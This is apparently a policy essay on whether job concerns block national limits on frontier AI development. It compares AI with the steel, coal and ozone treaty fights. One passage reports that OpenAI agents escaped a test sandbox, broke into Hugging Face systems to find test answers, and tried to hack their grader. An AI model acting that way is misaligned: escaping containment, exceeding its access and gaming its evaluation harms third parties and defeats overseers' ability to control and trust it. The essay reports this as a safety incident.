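# Domestic labour politics and national limits on frontier AI development

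## National limits on frontier AI and the three ways jobs enter the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. A small number of companies do most of that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a few Chinese firms not far behind them. During 2026, several leaders of the American companies began saying publicly that the work may have to slow down and that they want governments to help. Governments often refuse to limit an industry because the limit would eliminate jobs at home, as with steel and coal. AI may not fit this pattern, because the industry employs people but its products may replace a great many others. The same rule could therefore reduce work for electricians and protect the jobs of translators.

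### What a government could limit

A development limit restricts the building of more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in unusual detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to control it. Their treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into a model.) Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is severe, since by their figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. The treaty would still let people use the AI they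 already have.

A deployment limit restricts the use of existing models. For example, a law could forbid employers to dismiss anyone on an AI system's recommendation until a manager has reviewed the case. Laboratories could still train far stronger models under such a law. A training cap would limit that training but leave employers free to dismiss people on the recommendation of today's software.

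A data centre moratorium stops companies from building or expanding the facilities where they train and run AI models. For example, a county might issue no building permits for data centres for a year. A moratorium slows AI development only indirectly, because companies can still train models in existing facilities or build in another county. It also slows the everyday running of finished models. People who vote for a moratorium may have no view on frontier AI and object only to the noise or the power bills.

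Some measures fall between these types. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration held back finished models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another and split it into restricted tiers. These count as deployment limits here because nobody stopped either company from training its next model.

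### How limits became a live question in 2026

Proposals for a pause go back at least to 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks they made little sense then because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he changed his mind partly because AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

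Anthropic had raised the same worry on 4 June, when it called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Within days OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

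On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nolan reported that, in OpenAI's first account, the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Amodei later described a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the program that graded it. He conceded that the damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, but he worried about a more capable swarm with the same disposition, which he thought could exist within six to twelve months.

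A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually drew 1,386 signatures. They asked Washington to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let governments and companies control the speed of automated AI development. They did not call for any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause. They turned to a government because a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so none does, even though every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down together. The signatories pointed out that countries face the same pressure.

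Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him, as did Elon Musk of xAI. President Trump disagreed, and two days later he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Members of both parties had bills pending by then, but the House of Representatives was about to break for the midterm elections.

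The White House produced a voluntary accord instead. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* between them set out its four layers:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment
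- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- a committee of the board of directors that reads the auditors' reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Its text leaves open the possibility that Congress could later turn the steps into law. The accord was still a shift for the president, whose officials had distrusted the outside evaluators best placed to do such audits. But none of the four layers caps training or requires a licence for it, so a company could satisfy all of them and still train the largest model in history. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

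Anthropic went further at the end of November, when Amodei announced that it would delay the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that six weeks is "substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Weeks earlier METR, a non-profit organisation that had inspected Anthropic's internal data, had estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. In the essay accompanying the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked Congress for binding rules. Some would limit development directly by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability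 levels unless safety has improved to match.

He also wants to slow AI development. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that, under his proposal, a company could not use a markedly stronger new model to improve later ones for roughly the first 60 to 90 days. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before moving up a level. They did not explain what role a government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. At the start of December 2026, the United States had a voluntary accord, one company's self-imposed delay and several proposals, but no federal law limiting development.

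### Three groups of jobs

If a country adopted the 10²⁴ FLOP cap on its own, the cap would first affect jobs in building AI, meaning those in AI laboratories, chip making, data centre construction and operation, and power supply. An electrician who expected to wire the next giant training facility would find that it was no longer needed for training. It is harder to say how much work would disappear, because running existing models also requires data centres. Nvidia, which sells the chips, would expect fewer orders if there were fewer new models, and UA.News connects this to its chief executive Jensen Huang's opposition to a slowdown.

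Laboratory staff may be better placed than the electrician. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work during its delay, and that more than a hundred other employees were due to follow. The delay was short and the company had plenty of money, so this is weak evidence of what would happen under a cap that lasts for years.

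Jobs exposed to AI are those whose tasks AI systems can do or may soon do. For example, a translator's employer might already use AI for first drafts and keep her for the difficult passages. The cap under which the electrician lost a contract might protect the translator, since it would block a model that could handle those passages too. Scher and colleagues write that a halt under their treaty would be an effective tool against mass unemployment caused by AI, and that people who don't share their fear of extinction might support it for that reason. Their argument seems right only for displacement by future models, because the treaty would leave present ones in use. Employers are still finding out what present models can do, so the translator could lose her job even under the cap.

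A worker who fears losing her job might also prefer compensation, which addresses that fear without limiting AI development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed capital accounts, tax incentives, a larger social safety net and wage insurance, which typically makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job.

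The third group works in exporting firms that buy AI as an input and compete with foreign rivals. A national limit would at first have little effect on a machine-tool maker that designs its parts with AI, because the firm would keep the models it has. It would be at a disadvantage once foreign rivals could buy better ones. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. After that, the machine-tool maker might lose orders unless it could buy the foreign model too. If all the countries involved adopted the same cap, the firm would not fall behind its rivals, but the electrician would be no better off than before.

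Who loses depends on the limit. A state ban on hospitals using AI to decide which patients to treat first would protect some nursing work and barely affect the electrician. Under a data centre moratorium, the electrician again loses the contract, but the translator gains very little because her employer can use a model that runs in another state. Some people belong to two groups. A programmer at Anthropic helps build AI but also does work that AI can do, since Claude already writes most of the company's code.

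### Why some of these workers are easier to hear

A small group can defeat a much larger one when each of its members has more at stake. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would take $50,000 from each of 1,000 workers and give one dollar to each of 100 million other people, so that the gains total $100 million and the losses $50 million. Suppose also that one more person at a public meeting changes the chance of the rule's passing by one in a thousand. Attending is then worth $50 to a worker, who may well go, but only a tenth of a cent to someone who stands to gain, who has little reason to. The workers therefore fill the meeting, and the rule probably fails. Their interest is concentrated, while everyone else's is diffuse. A union strengthens the concentrated side further because its members are already organised.

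The interest in jobs building AI looks concentrated, especially in construction, where workers know which project a limit would stop. Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI also have a lot to lose individually, since a translator who loses her job loses as much as an electrician does. But their interest is diffuse because the threat is spread across hundreds of occupations, often with no common employer or union, and nobody knows whose work will go first. If AI visibly displaced one organised occupation, that occupation's interest would quickly become concentrated.

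According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market is in companies whose value depends on expectations about AI, and a record one third of the country's wealth is in the same shares. Opposition to a limit therefore includes a large, diffuse group of people with retirement accounts, though it isn't clear that they would object to a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced such a delay, but on the same day a broker gave the company a favourable first rating and it joined an MSCI stock index.

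Diffuse interests can also win, because voting is much easier than lobbying. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Eastland cites, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News quotes, argues that business loses power as an issue becomes more important to the public. But the poll question was about guardrails in general, and a voter could support them and still oppose a training cap that threatened a local data centre.

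Two questions follow for any government considering a limit. Does concern about jobs stop countries from limiting frontier AI, or do other obstacles, such as rivalry with China, mainly stop them? And when countries negotiate shared rules, does the same concern make agreement harder, or could the fear of losing jobs to AI make governments more willing to agree?

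## How job losses block limits on goods traded across borders

The familiar cases in which jobs block a limit involve trade-exposed goods, products whose domestic makers lose sales to foreign makers when domestic costs rise. Suppose a steel mill sells a tonne for $700 and spends $500 on ore, coal and electricity, leaving $200 for wages and profit. Its government then limits carbon emissions while other governments don't, and complying costs the mill $50 a tonne. The mill can't raise its price to $750, because its customers can buy foreign steel for $700, so it has only $150 a tonne left for wages and profit. Its older furnaces, which barely covered their wages before, now lose money and close, and foreign mills fill the orders.

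The job losses occur in a few places. A steel mill is often the main employer in its town, so people there know who lost work and blame the new law. The people who benefit from lower emissions live all over the country and hardly notice the benefit, as in Olson's account of concentrated and diffuse interests. The union and the company then lobby their legislators together.

Workers and owners normally bargain against each other over the $200. Economists explain their alliance with the specific-factors model, which Ronald Jones and Paul Samuelson each set out in 1971. A machine or a skill is specific to an industry if it would earn much less anywhere else. For example, a blast furnace can only make iron. If each tonne sells for P and costs m in materials and c in complying with the limit, workers and owners have (P − m − c) × Q to divide from Q tonnes. When foreign competition fixes P, a rise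 in c leaves both with less to divide. In the textbook version, only the owners are stuck, because workers can take jobs in other industries. But the alliance depends on the workers being stuck too, as a fifty-year-old steelworker may be if no other local employer wants his skills and nobody wants to buy his house.

If workers and capital move easily between industries, workers across industries should take one side on trade policy and owners the other. Stephen Magee tested this prediction against the lobbying over an American trade bill in the 1970s. He reported in *Three Simple Tests of the Stolper-Samuelson Theorem* (1980) that unions and employers took the same side in 19 of the 21 industries he examined.

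The alliance can weaken because some owners can eventually leave. At a congressional hearing in July 1997, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Global Climate Negotiations* (1998), the president of the American Farm Bureau Federation complained that farmers can't move their land when costs rise. At the same hearing, the head of the National Association of Manufacturers expected many manufacturers to move some of their work abroad, but their employees could not easily follow.

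### The leakage rate and what coordination can save

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to countries that do not restrict it. The leakage rate is the increase in the activity abroad divided by the reduction at home. If a country cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 2 million tonnes as a result, the rate is 20% and global emissions fall by 8 million tonnes. If the rate were above 100%, the limit would increase global emissions.

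Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies of climate policy in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014). The studies' estimates of carbon leakage, which came from economic models rather than observed trade, typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan examined actual trade flows in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019) and found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system had caused leakage. Their result is weak evidence about the effects of an expensive limit, because permits were cheap for much of the period and heavy industry received most of its permits free.

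Steelworkers can have reason to fear for their jobs even when average leakage is low. The average covers the whole economy, including power stations that face little foreign competition, and the rate for steel alone can be much higher. Jobs can also disappear without moving abroad.

Suppose a country's steel industry employs 100,000 people. If the country imposes a limit alone, customers switch to imports and 20,000 steelworkers lose their jobs. If every country imposes the same limit, no foreign mill has an advantage, but steel becomes more expensive everywhere, so builders use a little less of it and 3,000 of the country's steelworkers lose their jobs. Coordination therefore saves 17,000 jobs, but a union that cares only about its members' jobs would still prefer no limit at all. The union can truthfully complain that the limit is unfair because other countries have not adopted it, and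 still oppose the limit after they adopt it.

### The Senate's vote before Kyoto

The best-documented American case is the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. In 1995, the negotiating countries agreed that it would set binding emissions limits for developed countries and exempt developing ones, including China, India, Mexico and South Korea, from new commitments. On 25 July 1997, about five months before the final talks, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

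The U.S. Senate resolved in *S. Res. 98* (1997) that the United States should not sign an emissions agreement that bound developed countries unless it also gave developing countries "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same period. Nor should it sign one that would seriously harm the American economy. Jobs appear only in the preamble, where the senators warned of "significant job loss, trade disadvantages, increased energy and consumer costs". A developing country could apparently have met the first condition by promising only to slow the growth of its emissions, because the senators asked for commitments to "limit or reduce" them.

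The resolution did not bind the president. But a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can defeat one even if the other 66 support it.

The unions had made much the same demands months earlier. In a February 1997 statement, the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, argued that exempting fast-growing countries would encourage multinational companies to "export jobs, capital, and pollution". They wanted commitments from every country and a schedule that avoided unnecessary job losses in rich ones. *The Ambiguous History of Labor and Global Warming* (Brecher, 2007) quotes the statement.

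David Smith, the AFL-CIO's policy director, repeated the argument at the hearing in July, the day before the Senate voted. He appeared with the farmers' and manufacturers' representatives and agreed with much of what they had said. He said the AFL-CIO opposed a rushed treaty that left some countries free to pollute, but not every treaty. Representative Tom Campbell then pointed out that a country receiving American factories would have no such advantage if the treaty bound it too. Smith replied that all three groups had been trying to make this point.

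The United Mine Workers went further in opposing the Kyoto treaty. Its lawyer, Eugene Trisko, described its campaign at a hearing in an Ohio coal county, published as the House Committee on Resources' *Kyoto Global Warming Treaty's Impact on Ohio's Coal-Dependent Communities* (2003). The union had sent people to every major negotiating session since 1994, worked closely with the Senate on the Byrd-Hagel resolution and persuaded the AFL-CIO's leaders to adopt three resolutions against the treaty. In 1998 the union and the coal operators, the companies it normally bargained against, commissioned a study that estimated Kyoto would eliminate 70,000 jobs in Ohio by 2005. According to the Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads*, the miners' and carpenters' unions also sponsored television advertisements against the treaty with manufacturers,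 mining companies and the Chamber of Commerce.

American negotiators nevertheless agreed to the protocol in December 1997, which kept the exemption. It required developed countries to cut their combined emissions by at least 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States signed on 12 November 1998 (White House, *Statement By The Press Secretary*, 1998), but President Clinton never sent the treaty to the Senate. President Bush rejected it in March 2001. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, after Russia ratified it.

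### How far jobs explain the vote

A unanimous vote is poor evidence about motives, because there are no opponents to compare the supporters with. Senators from states with little coal or steel also voted for the resolution. John Kerry of Massachusetts voted for it too, though he wanted a climate treaty and thought developing countries should be part of it. He gave up little by voting yes, since the resolution left the negotiators free to improve the terms.

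Hagel's speech in the Congressional Record (1997) gives several reasons besides jobs. He doubted that the science had established a problem. He also thought a treaty that exempted about 130 countries could not work, since China was on course to become the largest emitter. He cited analysts who feared that global emissions might rise as industries moved to countries with weaker rules. Relocation alone could raise global emissions only if the leakage rate exceeded 100%, far above the estimates that Branger and Quirion later collected. At the House hearing the day before, the committee's chairman, Benjamin Gilman, listed agreements on missiles and other matters that he believed China had broken, and asked why anyone expected it to behave better on climate.

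The estimates of job losses were also very uncertain. An article that Hagel placed in the record cited a forecast of 250,000 lost American jobs, while the AFL-CIO cited forecasts that more than a million were at risk. Timothy Wirth, the State Department official in charge of the negotiations, told the House committee that employment would not automatically fall. He recalled that in the 1980s opponents of limits on sulphur pollution had predicted a cost of $2,000 a tonne, and that the actual cost was about $100. Since nobody knew how many jobs would be lost, the senators may have been responding to the unions and companies that warned them about job losses.

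Trade competition doesn't explain job losses in coal well. Trisko explained that power companies would meet a limit mainly by replacing coal with natural gas, which emits less carbon for the same electricity. An Ohio miner would then lose his job because power companies had switched to American gas, whatever China did. In the steel example, coordination reduces the loss from 20,000 jobs to 3,000, but a coal industry that would lose 20,000 jobs under a national limit might lose nearly as many under a global one.

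Yet the Mine Workers, like the AFL-CIO, asked for a global agreement. Trisko thought one was far away. He reported that a Chinese vice minister had told negotiators three times that China would not discuss limits for fifty years. A condition that nobody expects other countries to meet has the same effect as a refusal but sounds more reasonable. The demand also gave the miners a complaint they could share with unions in factories that competed with imports. It may still have been sincere, since miners would also suffer if factories powered by their coal moved abroad.

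The miners had good reason to be afraid. According to Trisko, Ohio had 5,866 coal miners in 1990 and 2,688 in 2000. During that decade, new limits on acid rain led power companies to buy lower-sulphur coal from elsewhere. Trisko blamed the limits for most of the lost production and jobs in the eastern coalfields. In Ohio, however, production fell by 37% while employment fell by 54%, so each miner was producing more coal. If output per miner had stayed the same, the state would have lost about 2,200 jobs instead of 3,200. About a third of the loss therefore came from mines needing fewer workers per tonne, which would probably have happened to some extent without the limits.

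Unions in other countries reacted differently to the same treaty. Common Dreams (2008) notes that unions in Europe, Canada and elsewhere supported Kyoto. Eurofound's *ETUC anticipates green job creation under Kyoto Protocol* reports that in 1999 the European unions' confederation expected energy-saving work to create jobs. Europe had accepted an 8% cut, and its industries faced competition from an exempt China just as America's did. So exposure to trade doesn't by itself determine what unions want. The president of the Farm Bureau explained the difference by saying that the Europeans were already phasing out coal and would meet their targets easily. If he was right, European unions had fewer jobs left to defend.

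American unions also disagreed among themselves. In its resolution *Global Warming* (2005), the American Federation of Teachers, whose members compete with no foreign producer, asked the United States to return to the negotiations. Brecher argues that the AFL-CIO, out of a tradition of solidarity, had let the unions of a few industries decide the whole federation's position.

Later votes make the motives easier to separate. In October 2003 a bill by John McCain and Joe Lieberman to cap American emissions without requiring China to do the same failed in the Senate by 55 votes to 43. Many senators were evidently willing to limit emissions without China, which the 1997 vote had hidden. *Carbon Geography* (2013), by Michael Cragg and colleagues, examined several congressional votes on climate and found that representatives of places with high emissions per person were less likely to support limits.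 But those places also tended to be poorer and more conservative. Local jobs are one plausible reason for the pattern, alongside fuel bills and ideology.

Concern about jobs therefore probably explains who organised against Kyoto and why so many Democrats opposed it, but it does not explain all 95 votes. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty failed in the United States over the question of developing countries. Senators could vote together on that question whether they worried about steelworkers, thought the treaty was useless or distrusted China.

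### Why the ozone treaty passed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The US Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to 0. Few people worked in CFC production. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. Workers in refrigerator factories could keep making refrigerators with a different coolant. In 1997, Representative Alcee Hastings recalled industry warnings of disaster and told a House committee that his new refrigerator had run well for a long time.

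The Montreal Protocol was easier on developing countries, as Kyoto would be. It let them delay their cuts by ten years, which would probably have failed the test that Byrd and Hagel set a decade later. The Senate still did not object in 1988, which supports the view that an exemption matters more when many workers fear losing their jobs to the exempt countries. But the delay had an end date, and members agreed to stop trading CFCs with nonmembers, so producers in countries that stayed out could not take customers in member countries.

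Some leakage happened anyway. During the Kyoto debate, a speaker at a U.S. House hearing complained that banning CFCs immediately in some countries but not others had created a black market. American prosecutors had reportedly called it more profitable than drugs. Wirth nevertheless described the CFC treaty as a triumph, with almost complete worldwide cooperation.

The two treaties also differed in what the United States stood to gain. Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that it had much more to gain from the Montreal Protocol. The government estimated at the time that phasing out CFCs would cost $21 billion and bring Americans more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country joined. In the estimates he used for Kyoto, American costs were well above American benefits. Comparing two treaties can't show whether senators cared more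 about these costs and benefits or about the small number of threatened jobs.

### Border charges and compensation

A border charge is meant to remove the foreign producer's advantage. In the example at the start of this section, the government would collect $50 on each imported tonne of steel made without a similar limit. Foreign steel would then cost $750, and the domestic mill could charge $750 too, which would restore the $200 it had for wages and profit. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied such a charge to imports of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods.

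Branger and Quirion found that such charges cut the mean leakage estimate from 14% to 6%. Some leakage remains because the charge doesn't help exports, where the European mill still has higher costs than its rivals. A border charge on steel also can't prevent leakage through fuel prices. When one group of countries burns less coal and oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more.

The charge can also shift the job losses to other workers. A carmaker now pays $750 for its steel and competes with foreign carmakers who pay $700. In *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018–2019 Tariffs on a Globally Connected U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (2019), Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce found that ordinary American tariffs reduced manufacturing employment overall, because higher costs for materials and retaliation by other countries outweighed the protection.

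Border charges have won over some former opponents of climate limits. In 2007 the electrical workers' union and American Electric Power, a large coal-burning utility, jointly proposed a border charge as part of an American emissions cap. A bill with a border provision and free permits for trade-exposed industries passed the House 219 to 212 in 2009. The border provision seems to have won some votes, but not enough to get the bill through the Senate, which never voted on it.

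Governments that choose compensation accept that jobs will go and pay the people who lose them. Senator Robert Byrd tried this in 1990, before he tried to stop the Kyoto Protocol. He proposed about $500 million for miners who would lose work under the new acid rain limits, but the Senate rejected it by one vote. Congress passed a smaller retraining programme instead.

The main American example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 to win support for lower tariffs. A group of laid-off workers asks the Department of Labor to certify that imports, or a move of production abroad, contributed to their dismissal. If it agrees, they can receive retraining and income support beyond ordinary unemployment insurance, and some older workers can receive wage insurance. For most of the 1960s the government approved no applications, and union leaders came to call the programme "burial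 insurance".

Two careful studies reached different conclusions about how much Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers who got into it. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program Under the 2002 Amendments* (2012), by Peter Schochet and colleagues, compared participants with similar unemployed workers. The participants earned less over the next four years, partly because they spent time in training. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman relied on the element of luck in who got help, since some government investigators approved more applications than others. He found that retrained workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by then.

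Hyman's result is probably the better guide, because his method better accounts for the possibility that people who enter the programme already had worse prospects, and because he followed them for longer. His result suggests that retraining can make up a useful part of a displaced worker's losses.

Most people who lose work to imports get nothing from Trade Adjustment Assistance, however. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American regions and found that government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents of that increase, and disability insurance for more than $8.

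The programme would have helped the Ohio miners even less. A miner who loses his job because a power station switches to American gas doesn't qualify, since no import was involved. An official of the Mine Workers explained at the Ohio hearing that retired miners' health care depended on continued coal production, and retraining a laid-off miner wouldn't help those retirees. Congress also let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022, so a union that gave up its opposition to a permanent limit in exchange for such payments could not be sure they would last.

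## How AI differs from a trade-exposed good

A national limit on steel production eliminates domestic jobs because customers can buy the same steel abroad. A country that stopped its own laboratories from training better AI models would likewise lose business to foreign laboratories. But AI laboratories employ few people, and many more workers elsewhere in the economy worry that the laboratories' products will replace them.

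### Small workforces and large revenues

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Its revenue over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which takes the figures from the company's IPO prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion. Nucor, the largest American steelmaker, reported about $31 billion in sales for all of 2024 and employed more than 30,000 people.

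The other laboratories are similar. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo 2026), a chart of the company's management, put its staff at roughly 4,500 in July. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI planned to grow to about 8,000. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. The only figure for Google DeepMind is an outside estimate of about 4,000 people, from Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?*. Together, the three companies employ about 14,000 people, or about 17,000 if OpenAI has hired as planned. Meta and xAI would add to the total, but many of the people counted work in sales and other jobs that a development limit would not directly affect.

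OpenAI's 110 employees in Britain received an average of about $3.1 million each in pay and shares in 2025, nearly 60 times the national median for full-time work, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). In the specific-factors model, a top researcher is more tied to her industry than a steelworker is. If she earns $3 million at a laboratory and could earn $300,000 writing ordinary software, a lasting cap on training might cost her $2.7 million a year. Her shares also give her the same interest as the company's investors.

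A laboratory employee who lost her job would not be out of work for long, and a legislator would struggle to present her as a victim. Her income also does not determine what she wants, since more than a thousand laboratory employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement.

The laboratories employ fewer people than their suppliers do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion (about 19% of revenue) on personnel and $8.9 billion (about 55%) on computing and infrastructure. Mint also reports that the company has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. So the jobs a legislator would defend are mainly in construction, chip making and power supply.

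### Workers who fear the product

Steel doesn't threaten the livelihoods of people outside the steel industry, though they may want cleaner air. A better AI model might replace a translator, so her interests are directly opposed to those of the people who build it. If a limit on AI worked, some of its beneficiaries would keep their salaries, a much larger gain than each person gets from a limit on steel emissions.

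Workers may still not campaign for a limit on AI development. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, accepts that worries about displacement have created real political energy in the United States. But he thinks the resistance is overwhelmingly about AI's energy needs and how people use it, for example in hiring and policing, rather than whether the country should stay at the frontier. He may be right about the campaigns so far, but workers who ask for protection from AI have not necessarily considered which kind of limit would provide it.

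In September 2026, Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint. The company still increased its workforce more than fivefold over roughly the same period. This is weak evidence that the fear of job losses is exaggerated, because Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times what it had been a year earlier. A translation agency with steady sales could not expect to automate on that scale and keep hiring.

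### How soon a foreign model would arrive

Foreign steel has to cross an ocean, and foreign mills may need years to build more furnaces. But a foreign laboratory can finish a model and sell access to it over the internet the same day. Koonin points out that anyone who holds a model's files can copy them in seconds. Some developers publish those files, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. A company could use one of these open-weight models, the strongest of which are currently Chinese, without dealing with a foreign seller.

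If only one country limits development, it may therefore only delay displacement there, and the length of the delay depends on how far foreign laboratories trail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

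Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests, which developers can prepare for, with results on private ones. The public tests appear to underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap measured at four months would really be nearly eight. The private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run the open models through outside hosting companies that make them perform worse.

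The gap also depends on the task. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July, was significantly worse than the best models at cyber tasks such as writing exploits. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), judged the same model capable of many of the coding and office tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. An employer may therefore find a model good enough to automate customer service even if it is too weak for hacking.

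Scher and colleagues' guess of six months falls in the middle of these estimates. The real delay could be longer, because all the measurements come from a period when followers could learn from a leader. They can do so through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms of service provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or around $2 billion over nine months, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other laboratories distilling its models. If American laboratories stopped improving their models, Chinese laboratories would soon have nothing better to copy. They might then reach the current frontier on schedule but advance more slowly beyond it.

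Koonin doubts that any one country could hold back AI development for long. He writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and an account with a cloud company. That may be enough to adapt a published model, but not to train a frontier model, as Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill for six months of computing and infrastructure suggests. Part of that bill was for running models it had already finished.

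Few organisations can spend such sums, and most of them are American or Chinese, so a limit covering both countries would hold for longer than one covering either alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if no other country joined, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### AI as an input to exports

Trade exposure can also return through the firms that buy AI. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The number of customers who spent that much rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. OpenAI claimed more than 9 million paying business users in February (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). These figures are better evidence that large companies use AI than that they depend on it, since many of them pay a single engineer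 more than $100,000.

Suppose a machine-tool maker sells a machine for $100,000 and spends $20,000 of that on design and software. A new AI model halves the design and software cost, so a foreign rival that has the model can charge $90,000. If the domestic firm can buy the same model, it can match that price, whichever country trained the model. If the government forbids the purchase, the firm is like the steel mill: it has higher costs than its rivals and can't raise its price. A ban meant to protect workers from displacement therefore exposes other workers to foreign competition.

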